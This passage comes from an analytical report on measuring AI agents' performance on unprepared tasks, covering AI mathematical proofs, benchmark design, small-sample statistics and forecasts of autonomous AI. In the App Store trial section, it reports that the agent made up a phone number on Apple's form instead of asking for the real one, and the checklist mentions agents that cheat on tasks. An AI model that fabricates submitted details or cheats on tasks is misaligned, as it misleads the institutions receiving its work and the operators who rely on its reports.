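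One of the problems was Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The problem is to determine whether an algorithm could tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. A certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers would have extended that result to fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula, and relies on two other new results from the same release.

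OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

Many of the results came with proof code that a computer can check. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports 300 such main results from the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42%. OpenAI planned to add more, and Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) put the share at about 45%.

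### What a 9% success rate measures

These figures give two success rates:

$$\frac{372}{4000}\approx 9.3\%, \qquad \frac{0.63\times 372}{4000}\approx 5.9\%$$

The 9.3% includes partial progress, while the 5.9% counts only full solutions.

Both are fairly close to first-attempt rates, because the model usually had one prompt and no solution to copy. But OpenAI could have run the same prompt several times. If it ran every problem five times and published any success, and all the problems were equally hard, a 9.3% success rate would mean about a 2% chance per run. OpenAI also published just ten of the prompts, so outsiders can't check whether the others contained hints.

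The success rate depends heavily on which problems people choose. In 2025, a team of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions by writing and scoring programs, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on about a third of them. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, used ten problems from mathematicians' own unpublished work. The mathematicians had already solved these problems, so they were known to be solvable. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, presented only successes.

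| Set of problems | Problems tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | Improved the best known result on 23 (34%) and matched it on 36 |
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | Probably solved at least 5 (50%) |
| OpenAI's August 2026 release | Not stated | New results on 10 |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | About 4,000 | Fully solved about 234 (6%) and made progress on 372 (9%) |

The October problems were unsolved, and some may be out of reach of any current technique. A mathematician with three hours for one of them would almost certainly fail. The table therefore doesn't show that AI became worse at mathematics between February and October, and 9% isn't a useful estimate of an agent's chance of completing a new job at a company.

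The number of attempts still matters. Willison (2026) pointed out that the August release cost less than $2,000 per solved problem, but OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If the success rate were one in a thousand, 4,000 problems would yield about four successes, so the October results are not a few lucky finds picked from a huge number of failures.

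The failures also add to the cost. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for an average result costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. That is still cheap compared with months of a mathematician's salary.

### How much people helped with the Riemann hypothesis

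Some of the most important results involved more than one prompt. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function in the vertical strip with real parts between 0 and 1 lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur.

AI systems approached the proof in stages. In August, an Anthropic staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but made progress on a related problem. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude, building on decades of earlier research, raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the centre line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

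In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no zero in the critical strip has a real part below 1/8, so the proof excludes a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded only thin regions along the strip's edges, which narrow as the imaginary part grows. The result limits the error in the predicted number of primes below *x* to roughly $x^{7/8}$, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly $x^{1/2}$. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this proof, so Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

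On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof that he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

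The proof is therefore weaker evidence than most of the October results of what an agent can do alone. But Alpöge didn't know the answer, so his guidance couldn't have given it away as a benchmark builder's hint might. It isn't clear how much of the difference between Claude's failure in August and the success in November came from his guidance and how much from a better model.

Four days later, OpenAI released AI solutions to two major problems in optimisation, which Huiberts (November 2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. One is an algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under limits written as linear inequalities, such as the cheapest set of deliveries that keeps every shop in stock. The algorithm solves these problems efficiently, in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.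 The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programmes, moves along such edges. The disproof implies that no version of that method can always be fast, so the new algorithm can't be a refinement of it.

### How a proof checker replaces the judge

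Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. For example, the formal statement that the sum of two even numbers is even says that for any whole numbers *m* and *n*, if *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for some whole numbers *a* and *b*, then *m* + *n* = 2*c* for some whole number *c*. The proof has to supply *c*, which is *a* + *b*, and cite the rule that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*).

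A small program called the kernel then compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. If the proof gives *ab* where *c* is needed, or leaves a gap, the kernel rejects it. A long proof can cite earlier theorems, many from a shared library called Mathlib, but the kernel has to check those too. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or require anyone to understand the argument.

Mathematicians were able to confirm Alpöge's proof within a day, although it runs to 17 million lines of code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that an independent group used several proof checkers to verify every step. If one checker had a fault, another would probably have caught any error it missed.

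Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. If someone defined "even" incorrectly, Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. But reading a statement takes much less work than reading a proof. For OpenAI's August release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The formal statement of OpenAI's result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick.

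Without a proof checker, even the number of successes can be uncertain. For First Proof, OpenAI had to submit ordinary written arguments, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The company first counted six correct solutions and later dropped one from its count, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

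A proof that passes Lean is correct, provided the formal statement matches the problem and the checker works. The tests in most software benchmarks are less reliable, and often pass patches that a project's maintainers would reject.

Still, a correct proof can be poor mathematics. The benchmark on Lean's own leaderboard accepts any correct solution, however unreadable. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof, but it grew past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true have much the same problem as a software maintainer with a working patch that nobody can follow.

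### What comes with an open problem

Of the four kinds of help that agents can get, an open problem lacks only precedent, and only in part.

An agent working on an open mathematical problem has a simple working environment, because a proof consists of text. The agent doesn't need anyone's permission, and a wrong step does no lasting damage. The problem is specified about as precisely as a task can be, and mathematicians often spent years finding the right question before any agent saw it. A proof checker or an expert reader can grade the result.

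Open mathematical problems also come with plenty of documentation. Textbooks explain the established techniques, and papers on a famous problem often describe which approaches failed and why. An employee working with an undocumented ordering system has no such material to consult.

An open problem has no published solution, but many published techniques might lead to one. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes by filtering out the rest. The paper's stated main contribution, however, is making two existing methods compatible.

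Outsiders can't always be sure that an answer is new, since a forgotten paper may contain it, and unpublished work is even harder to rule out. In September 2026, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had been exchanging rumours about where the proof came from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. This dispute concerns one proof, so it hardly affects the overall evidence from hundreds of results across many fields.

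AI proofs of open problems do not count as unprepared work. The problems had no known solution, but mathematicians had done most of the preparation, in some cases over more than a century.

### New answers and old techniques

These results seem to support two conclusions about AI. The first is that it doesn't only repeat what it has seen. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the 372 sets of results could use them to do all sorts of new things. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called the zeta function result one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). Experts had misjudged what was possible, so the model can't simply have completed a proof that everyone expected.

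The other conclusion is that AI can manage a new problem when the question is exact. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) thinks the October release could be a step towards general AI, but could equally be just a "clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" that works only where a program can check the answers. He objects that OpenAI didn't disclose how it trained the model or whether the model used Lean while searching for proofs.

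The released work offers some evidence that the successes don't depend on Lean, a program that can tell the agent after each step whether it is right. More than half of the October manuscripts had no Lean proof when they appeared, which suggests that the model could often find a correct argument without one. In August, the model found the solutions, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and only afterwards did the model translate the arguments into Lean.

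AI proofs of open problems complicate the explanation that agents succeed mainly where they can run an easy check, such as a software test. A mathematical argument allows a different kind of check, in which a reader tests each step against the one before it. OpenAI's model may have learned to do this from graded practice in training. If so, training matters more in mathematics than Greenblatt's comparison of software tasks suggests. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to settle this.

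The two conclusions are compatible. The results refute the strong claim that AI can only reproduce solutions from its training data, because these solutions weren't in it. They don't refute the weaker claim that AI mostly combines known techniques, but most human proofs do that too. They also provide no evidence about problems where someone first has to decide what the question is. A better test of the ability to choose questions would be whether AI systems can propose definitions and conjectures that mathematicians choose to work on.

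### Other fields with exact questions

Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in encryption and digital signatures, closely resembles mathematics. The designers of a scheme state how much work an attacker would need, and an attack succeeds if it needs much less. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the attack effectively halves the scheme's key strength and took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find. HAWK was not in use, but it had survived two years of expert review.

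The experts who reviewed HAWK had not found this weakness, so Claude had no solution to copy. But it had a published design, a large literature on similar schemes and a clear standard of success. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, which suggests they could confirm the attack quickly.

People still gave some direction. Willison quotes a prompt with instructions to look for hard findings rather than settle for easy ones. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve noticed that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to improve its results, though they didn't know why. An agent may therefore be capable of difficult new work but still stop too early unless someone asks for more.

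Algorithm design is another close match, as the linear programming result shows. Some software work could come close if programmers wrote an exact specification and had a proof checker confirm that the program meets it. Most software has no such specification, and writing one can be the hardest part. In the git example, the specification would have to forbid overwriting files outside the project's folder before any checker could catch the problem.

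Mathematical proofs differ from machine-learning research, which looks similar because it produces scores. A lucky training run can raise a score, but repeating a failed proof doesn't make it valid.

Drug design is further away. A chemist can state exactly which protein a molecule should block, and a simulation can score candidates in minutes. But the simulation may be wrong, and finding out whether a drug helps patients takes years of trials. An agent could therefore find a molecule that scores very well in simulation but isn't a useful drug.

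## How can performance on unprepared tasks be measured?

Every test described so far left some of the usual help in place, so measuring an agent's first attempt at an unprepared task requires a different test design. Research groups have already used most of the necessary precautions, but usually only one or two at a time.

### A procedure for testing first attempts

Evaluators should start with tasks that are newer than the model's training data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. How much this matters seems to vary. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on Java programming tasks fell from 52.0% to 32.8% for tasks published after its training data ended. But *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published research findings, reports that agents did not do consistently better on older findings when the tasks were of similar difficulty.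 *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well on compiler faults fixed after the models' release as on those fixed before. Newer tasks may also be harder or easier for unrelated reasons. Still, checking a task's date is easy, and using newer tasks removes one explanation for a high score.

The tasks should also stay secret from the model and from the people who tune the agent. Otherwise, the agent's first run is not a first attempt for those people.

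For the same reason, evaluators should choose a general harness before they see any results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, where the agent has to rerun the code of a published study and report a result. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex harness but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a harness written for this benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved every task in at least one harness, so an evaluator who picked the best harness for each task afterwards could have reported 100%, but a company with one new job has to pick a harness before it knows which one will work.

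Evaluators can commit to a set-up before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol that researchers registered in March 2026 and ran on six models released later, so nobody could have adjusted the prompts to suit those models.

The agent then gets one run at each task, with no memory of the others. Within the run, it may test and revise its work as often as the real job would allow. Extra runs help show how much luck was involved, but evaluators should report them separately, since pass@k doesn't measure success on the first attempt. If the equipment needs a trial run, evaluators should use a different task for it.

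When people have to step in during a long run, evaluators should log each intervention, the reason for it, and whether a human worker would have needed the same help. Nadgir and colleagues did something similar when they studied people and an agent reproducing published results together. In 19 of 25 sessions, the agent did everything except two set-up steps that the researchers had assigned to the person. In another, the agent made major errors and the person had to redirect it, a difference that a count of finished sessions would not show.

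At least one qualified person who is new to the work should try the same task as the agent, with the same files and instructions. If that person also fails, the instructions may be inadequate or the task impossible. When Nadgir and colleagues had people reproduce results without AI, 5 of 25 sessions reached the three-hour limit, so an agent that ran out of time on those studies wouldn't necessarily be worse than a person. Someone who already knows the company would be a poor comparison, because the test would then partly measure the value of that knowledge.

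Evaluators should also settle the grading criteria before they read any results. Otherwise they may relax the standard for an answer they like or think of a new requirement for one they don't. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers wrote their criteria into a file before collecting any data and recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Their rule was not to change the file even if they later found a flaw in it.

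A fixed grader can still be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including a scoring bug in HCAST that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. If evaluators find such a bug, they should publish both the original and the corrected result.

### Removing one kind of help at a time

This procedure produces a success rate but doesn't show why the agent failed. To find out, evaluators can run the same tasks with different kinds of help missing. Agents suit this experiment better than people do, because a fresh copy of an agent doesn't remember the task.

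Tools and documentation are easy to remove. Evaluators can also stop the agent from running the grader while still using it to score the result. Deleting the worked examples removes only some of the precedent, so a stricter test needs tasks with newly invented rules or research tasks with the method withheld.

In an invented example, an agent gets 100 bookkeeping tasks, in which it has to match a company's payments to its invoices and explain every difference. With full help, the agent has working accounting software, a manual, a program that checks its answer, and examples of last year's finished work.

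| What the agent lacks | Success rate if it lacks only this | Success rate if it also lacks everything above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Working software | 74% | 74% |
| Manual | 75% | 66% |
| Program that checks its answer | 68% | 41% |
| Worked examples | 77% | 30% |

In the right-hand column, the score falls by 14 percentage points when the agent loses the software and the manual. The company can avoid that drop by supplying both. The score falls another 25 points when the agent loses the checking program, which suggests that it often makes mistakes it could have fixed if it had noticed them. A better manual wouldn't help much with those mistakes, but a new check or a human reviewer might. The last 11-point drop comes from losing the worked examples, which nobody could supply for a completely new kind of job. The final score of 30% is the closest figure to an unprepared first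 attempt, though the agent still has a clear goal and whatever it learned in training.

The middle column shows why evaluators shouldn't remove help in only one order. Removing just the worked examples lowers the score by 3 points, but removing them when everything else is already missing lowers it by 11. Perhaps the agent uses old examples to check its work when it has no program for that. The four separate drops add up to 26 points, but removing all the help at once lowers the score by 50, so each kind of help partly makes up for the lack of another. Testing every combination would take 16 versions of each task. A smaller design uses six: one with full help, four with one kind missing, and one with none.

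A small drop in score may also be due to chance. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a fall from 80% to 74% could mean that 10 tasks changed from success to failure and 4 changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this type with the original version of the benchmark. At the easiest level, the agent got the output of code that had already run. At the middle level, it had to run the code but got a Dockerfile, a script for building the software environment automatically. At the hardest level, it got only the study's code, data and basic instructions. The best agent, running GPT-4o, scored 60%, 58% and 21%. Its score barely fell when it had to run the code, but fell by about 36 points when it also had to build the environment. The comparison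 is imperfect because the harness contained different hints at each level.

Those results come from a 2024 model. In 2026, Nadgir and colleagues used a corrected version of the hardest level, on which the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. Newer agents evidently have much less trouble with a missing software environment, at least when the code is known to work.

Measuring how much help matters to performance requires testing agents on the same tasks with and without it. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 machine-learning problems without any starting code. The agents beat the best published human result on four and fell short on the other 16. To learn how much the missing code affected these results, evaluators would have to run the same problems with the code supplied.

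### What a few tasks can show

Unprepared tasks are expensive, so evaluators often have only a handful. Suppose an agent fails all *n* of them. If its true success rate on such tasks is *p*, the chance of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent tasks, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
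|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The two rejected papers in the shadow evaluations therefore don't rule out an agent that succeeds on most questions of that kind, and no other result on two questions could have done so. The formula also works for successes. If an agent completes every task, the lower limit on its success rate is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*, which is 5% after one success and 22% after two.

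The formula that many benchmark reports use for error bars doesn't work here because it calculates uncertainty from the observed success rate. When every attempt fails, the error bar has no width and the result looks certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested several alternatives on simulated evaluations. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard correction for small samples, or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. The Bayesian calculation gives upper limits somewhat below those in the table, about 63% after two failures and 17% after fifteen. The choice between these alternatives makes little difference with fifteen tasks, and no method can give a precise estimate from only two.

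These limits assume that the tasks are independent, so running one task 15 times doesn't count as running 15 tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 30% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a 70% chance of failing a randomly chosen task 15 times in a row. After those 15 failures, an evaluator who used the table would wrongly conclude that the agent's success rate was below 18%.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task gives the same result. If evaluators run each of *n* tasks *m* times, the runs are worth about as much as this number of independent tasks:

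$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In the earlier example, the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, so *ρ* is 2/3. Six runs of one task are then equivalent to running about 1.4 tasks once each, and more runs can't raise that number above 1.5.

Different tasks can overlap in the same way. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points depending on which problems Qiu drew. When they came from 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The effect was weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software projects measured performance about as precisely as 26 tasks chosen at random from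 the whole benchmark.

The test of follow-up research questions from ten scientists has the same problem, because all nine agents answered the same 15 questions. Treating their 135 failed papers as independent tasks would give an upper limit of 2% on the success rate. For any one agent, the limit is 18%, or slightly higher if questions from the same scientist resemble each other.

### New tasks don't stay new

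Each unprepared task stays unprepared only briefly, which limits the value of collecting more of them. Once evaluators have run a task, they know where agents go wrong and may adjust the next harness to help. The company that hosts the model has also received the task. If the evaluators publish it, other people will post solutions, and developers may train on them. Even an open mathematical conjecture stops being an unprepared task once someone publishes a proof.

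Careful checking before publication doesn't prevent this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 93 professional developers screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for unclear issues and faulty tests. They improved the benchmark but couldn't control what happened to the tasks afterwards.

Writing a fair task is also preparation. Siegel and colleagues began with 5,090 packages of research code and kept 90. Among other things, the code had to run in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, produce clearly labelled results and be known to work. These rules make the tasks fair, but they also remove part of the job. A real researcher doesn't know in advance whether a study's code works, and has to decide when to give up. Siegel and colleagues found that in a 2022 challenge to reproduce machine-learning papers, only 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data were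 fully reproducible.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by using jobs that somebody already wants done. The agent gets the same message and files that an employee would have received, with the gaps and mistakes left in. The person who needs the work then judges it against criteria written beforehand. Some of these jobs will be impossible, which is another reason to have people attempt them too. This method requires less preparation from evaluators but more expert time for grading.

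### Secret sets, fresh tasks and open-world trials

New tasks soon stop being new, and evaluators have three main ways to deal with this. They can keep a set of tasks secret, keep producing fresh ones, or run a few long trials in the real world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls such trials open-world evaluations. In each one, an agent works on a single long, messy task, usually with real services or users. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they read its logs afterwards instead of relying on a score.

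| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret task set | Expensive to write and guard, but cheap to run again | Repeated use reveals the tasks, and developers can practise on similar ones |
| Steady supply of fresh tasks | Continuing work for task writers, or less if a program writes the tasks | New tasks may differ in difficulty, so scores from different dates are hard to compare |
| Open-world evaluation | From under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars per trial, plus expert time | One trial says little about the usual success rate, and others can't repeat it exactly |

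The first two remedies can work together. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* benchmark moves some private tasks into its public set about every six months and bases its official leaderboard on tasks that are still private. People can inspect the released tasks without spoiling the current test, but someone has to keep writing new ones.

Programs can write tasks more cheaply, but the results are harder to interpret. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) automatically generated new tasks for the customer-service settings of an existing benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the original tasks, depending on the setting, and between 28% and 61% on the new ones. The new tasks were also deliberately harder, with less cooperative customers and misleading database records, so the lower scores don't show that the model had only learned the old tasks. Measuring how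 much the newness mattered would require comparing old and new tasks of equal difficulty.

*SWE-Future* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in software. Tasks from a project's history are realistic but may have leaked, while wholly artificial ones may not resemble anything the project needs.

Tasks that depend on live websites also go out of date when the websites change. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. This lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

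Secret sets are best for estimating a success rate, because evaluators can run many tasks under the same conditions. Open-world evaluations are better for finding problems that nobody thought to test.

### Publishing an app

In their first open-world evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the other steps, such as arranging security certificates, writing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and responding to its reviewers. People spent about eight hours setting up the agent's computer, accounts and permissions, and did two practice runs that stopped before submission.

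The agent built an app for breathing exercises and submitted it in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple approved it ten days later. The agent spent about $975 checking whether Apple had replied, even though it changed its method partway through and cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth intervention was avoidable, since the agent had lost track of login details it had already received.

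The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for the real one, though this didn't affect the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged this. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing. An automatic grader that only checked whether the app was in the store would have recorded a complete success.

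The trial shows that an agent could get through an official process outside its control with very little help, but not how often it would. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Apple's reviewers also raised no objections, so the agent never had to deal with a rejection. Because of the practice runs, the building stage wasn't a first attempt for the people who set up the agent. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know what agents can do under favourable conditions, because such abilities may soon become common. Practice runs and human help make sense for that purpose. A company that wants to predict how its own first attempt will go should leave them out, or at least account for the time and money they take.

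### What a benchmark report should disclose

Published reports often leave out what readers need to judge how close a score is to a first attempt. When Zhu and colleagues compared ten popular agent benchmarks with a checklist of good practice, none met every reporting standard, and eight didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their own design or implementation. A report on unprepared performance should include at least the following:

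- when the evaluators wrote the tasks, who has seen them, and when the model's training data ended
- how they chose the tasks, and how many they rejected and why
- which tools, documents and worked examples the agent had, and whether it could run the grader
- which harness they used, when they chose it, and how much they practised on these or similar tasks
- the number of separate tasks and where they came from, the number of runs per task, and the success rate of first runs with a suitable error bar
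- every human intervention, with the reason for it
- how people with the same information did, including those who failed
- when the evaluators fixed the grading criteria, and the results before and after any correction
- how they counted runs in which the agent cheated or refused the task
- the cost of preparation, of all runs including failures, and of human grading

Evaluators should also release the agent's logs, but doing so reveals the tasks. If the tasks are secret, evaluators can let an independent reviewer read the logs in confidence, then publish the logs after retiring the tasks.

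## What does the gap imply for forecasts of autonomous AI?

Nobody has yet tested agents on enough unprepared tasks, over enough years, to plot a trend. Forecasters therefore rely heavily on prepared tasks, for which METR has data on models going back to 2019. If agents can manage only much shorter tasks without that preparation, forecasts based on those data will give dates that are too early.

### From a trend to a date

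A forecast based on time horizons needs the current horizon *H*₀, the horizon *H*\* at which some milestone occurs, and the doubling time *d*. If *d* stays constant, the wait is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

Suppose the milestone is an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The current horizon is about a working week, or 40 hours. The horizon has to grow 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

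The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used this method to forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That lower requirement, which rests on his judgment of one model, by itself brings the date forward by about six months at his new doubling time.

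By August, the group considered the choice of *H*\* a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. If a company needs people to decide what to build, it might keep its engineers no matter how long the tasks are that agents can complete.

The doubling time is uncertain too. *METR Time Horizons* compares the original doubling time of 7 months with one of about 3.5 months for newer models, and warns that the faster trend could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for November, which is close to 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

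Errors in the current horizon matter less. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by about four months. Accounting for the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would move the date by at most two months.

### What a shorter horizon would cost

If the horizon on unprepared tasks is *k* times shorter than on prepared ones, and both double at the same rate, every milestone that depends on unprepared work arrives later by

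$$\Delta T = d\,\log_2 k$$

If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a factor of 20 adds about 16 months to the forecast and a factor of 100 adds about 24. These factors are illustrative, because nobody has measured *k*.

The delay is much longer if agents also improve more slowly on unprepared tasks. If those horizons double every 7 months, the gap after *t* months is

$$k(t) = k_0 \cdot 2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{3.6}-\frac{1}{7}\right)}$$

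A 20-fold gap would grow to about 60-fold in a year. The table shows how long an agent with a horizon of one working week on prepared tasks would take to reach a horizon of one working year on unprepared ones.

| Current gap *k* | Wait if unprepared horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 40 months |
| 4-fold | 28 months | 54 months |
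| 20-fold | 36 months | 70 months |
| 100-fold | 44 months | 86 months |

Halving the rate of progress delays the milestone more than a 20-fold gap does. That 20-fold figure is Greenblatt's estimate, and it compares METR's suite with tasks that are even easier to check. Estimates of the gap for work inside AI companies differ by a factor of more than ten, but the resulting dates differ by little more than a year. In the same post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, which would delay the milestone by four to six months. Naam's estimates of 33-fold for OpenAI's internal work and 41-fold for Google's would delay it by 18 or 19 months.

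The evidence on the rate of improvement is mixed. In METR's data up to May 2025, agents improved as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. But Greenblatt thinks that agents' judgment improves substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. His tentative explanation is that judgment comes mostly from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), except in fields where developers train models intensively. He guesses that pretraining is advancing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Doubling every 7 months would be about half as fast as the current trend.

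Both formulas assume a constant doubling time. Greenblatt expects doublings to get shorter on easily checked tasks, because an agent that can notice and repair all its mistakes can finish a task of any length. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, a 20-fold gap would delay the working-year milestone by about 7 months instead of 16.

The delay also applies only to milestones that require work nobody has prepared. Greenblatt lists some parts of AI research that are easy to check, such as writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description or building well-specified internal tools. Most of the rest requires expensive experiments or good judgment.

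### The slowest part of the work

If agents become very fast at some parts of a job, the remaining parts determine how long it takes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the computer scientists behind the shadow evaluations, make this argument in AI as Normal Technology. It uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

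$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f)+\dfrac{f}{s}}$$

If agents can do 80 days of the work in a 100-day project a hundred times as fast, that part takes 0.8 days. The other 20 days remain, so the project takes 20.8 days, a 4.8-fold speed-up. Even if agents did their part instantly, the speed-up would be only fivefold.

The 80% is only an example, and the result depends heavily on it. If agents can speed up half the work a hundredfold, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. If they can speed up 99% of it that much, the whole goes about 50 times as fast.

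Kapoor and Narayanan suggest several things that could hold AI research back, including limited computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments. Open-ended research could be another, since agents did it poorly in their tests, though they say it isn't clear that AI progress depends on it. Other obstacles may not be visible until they start to matter. They expect agents to bring fast progress on checkable goals, such as making AI systems more efficient, but don't think this will lead to explosive progress in all areas.

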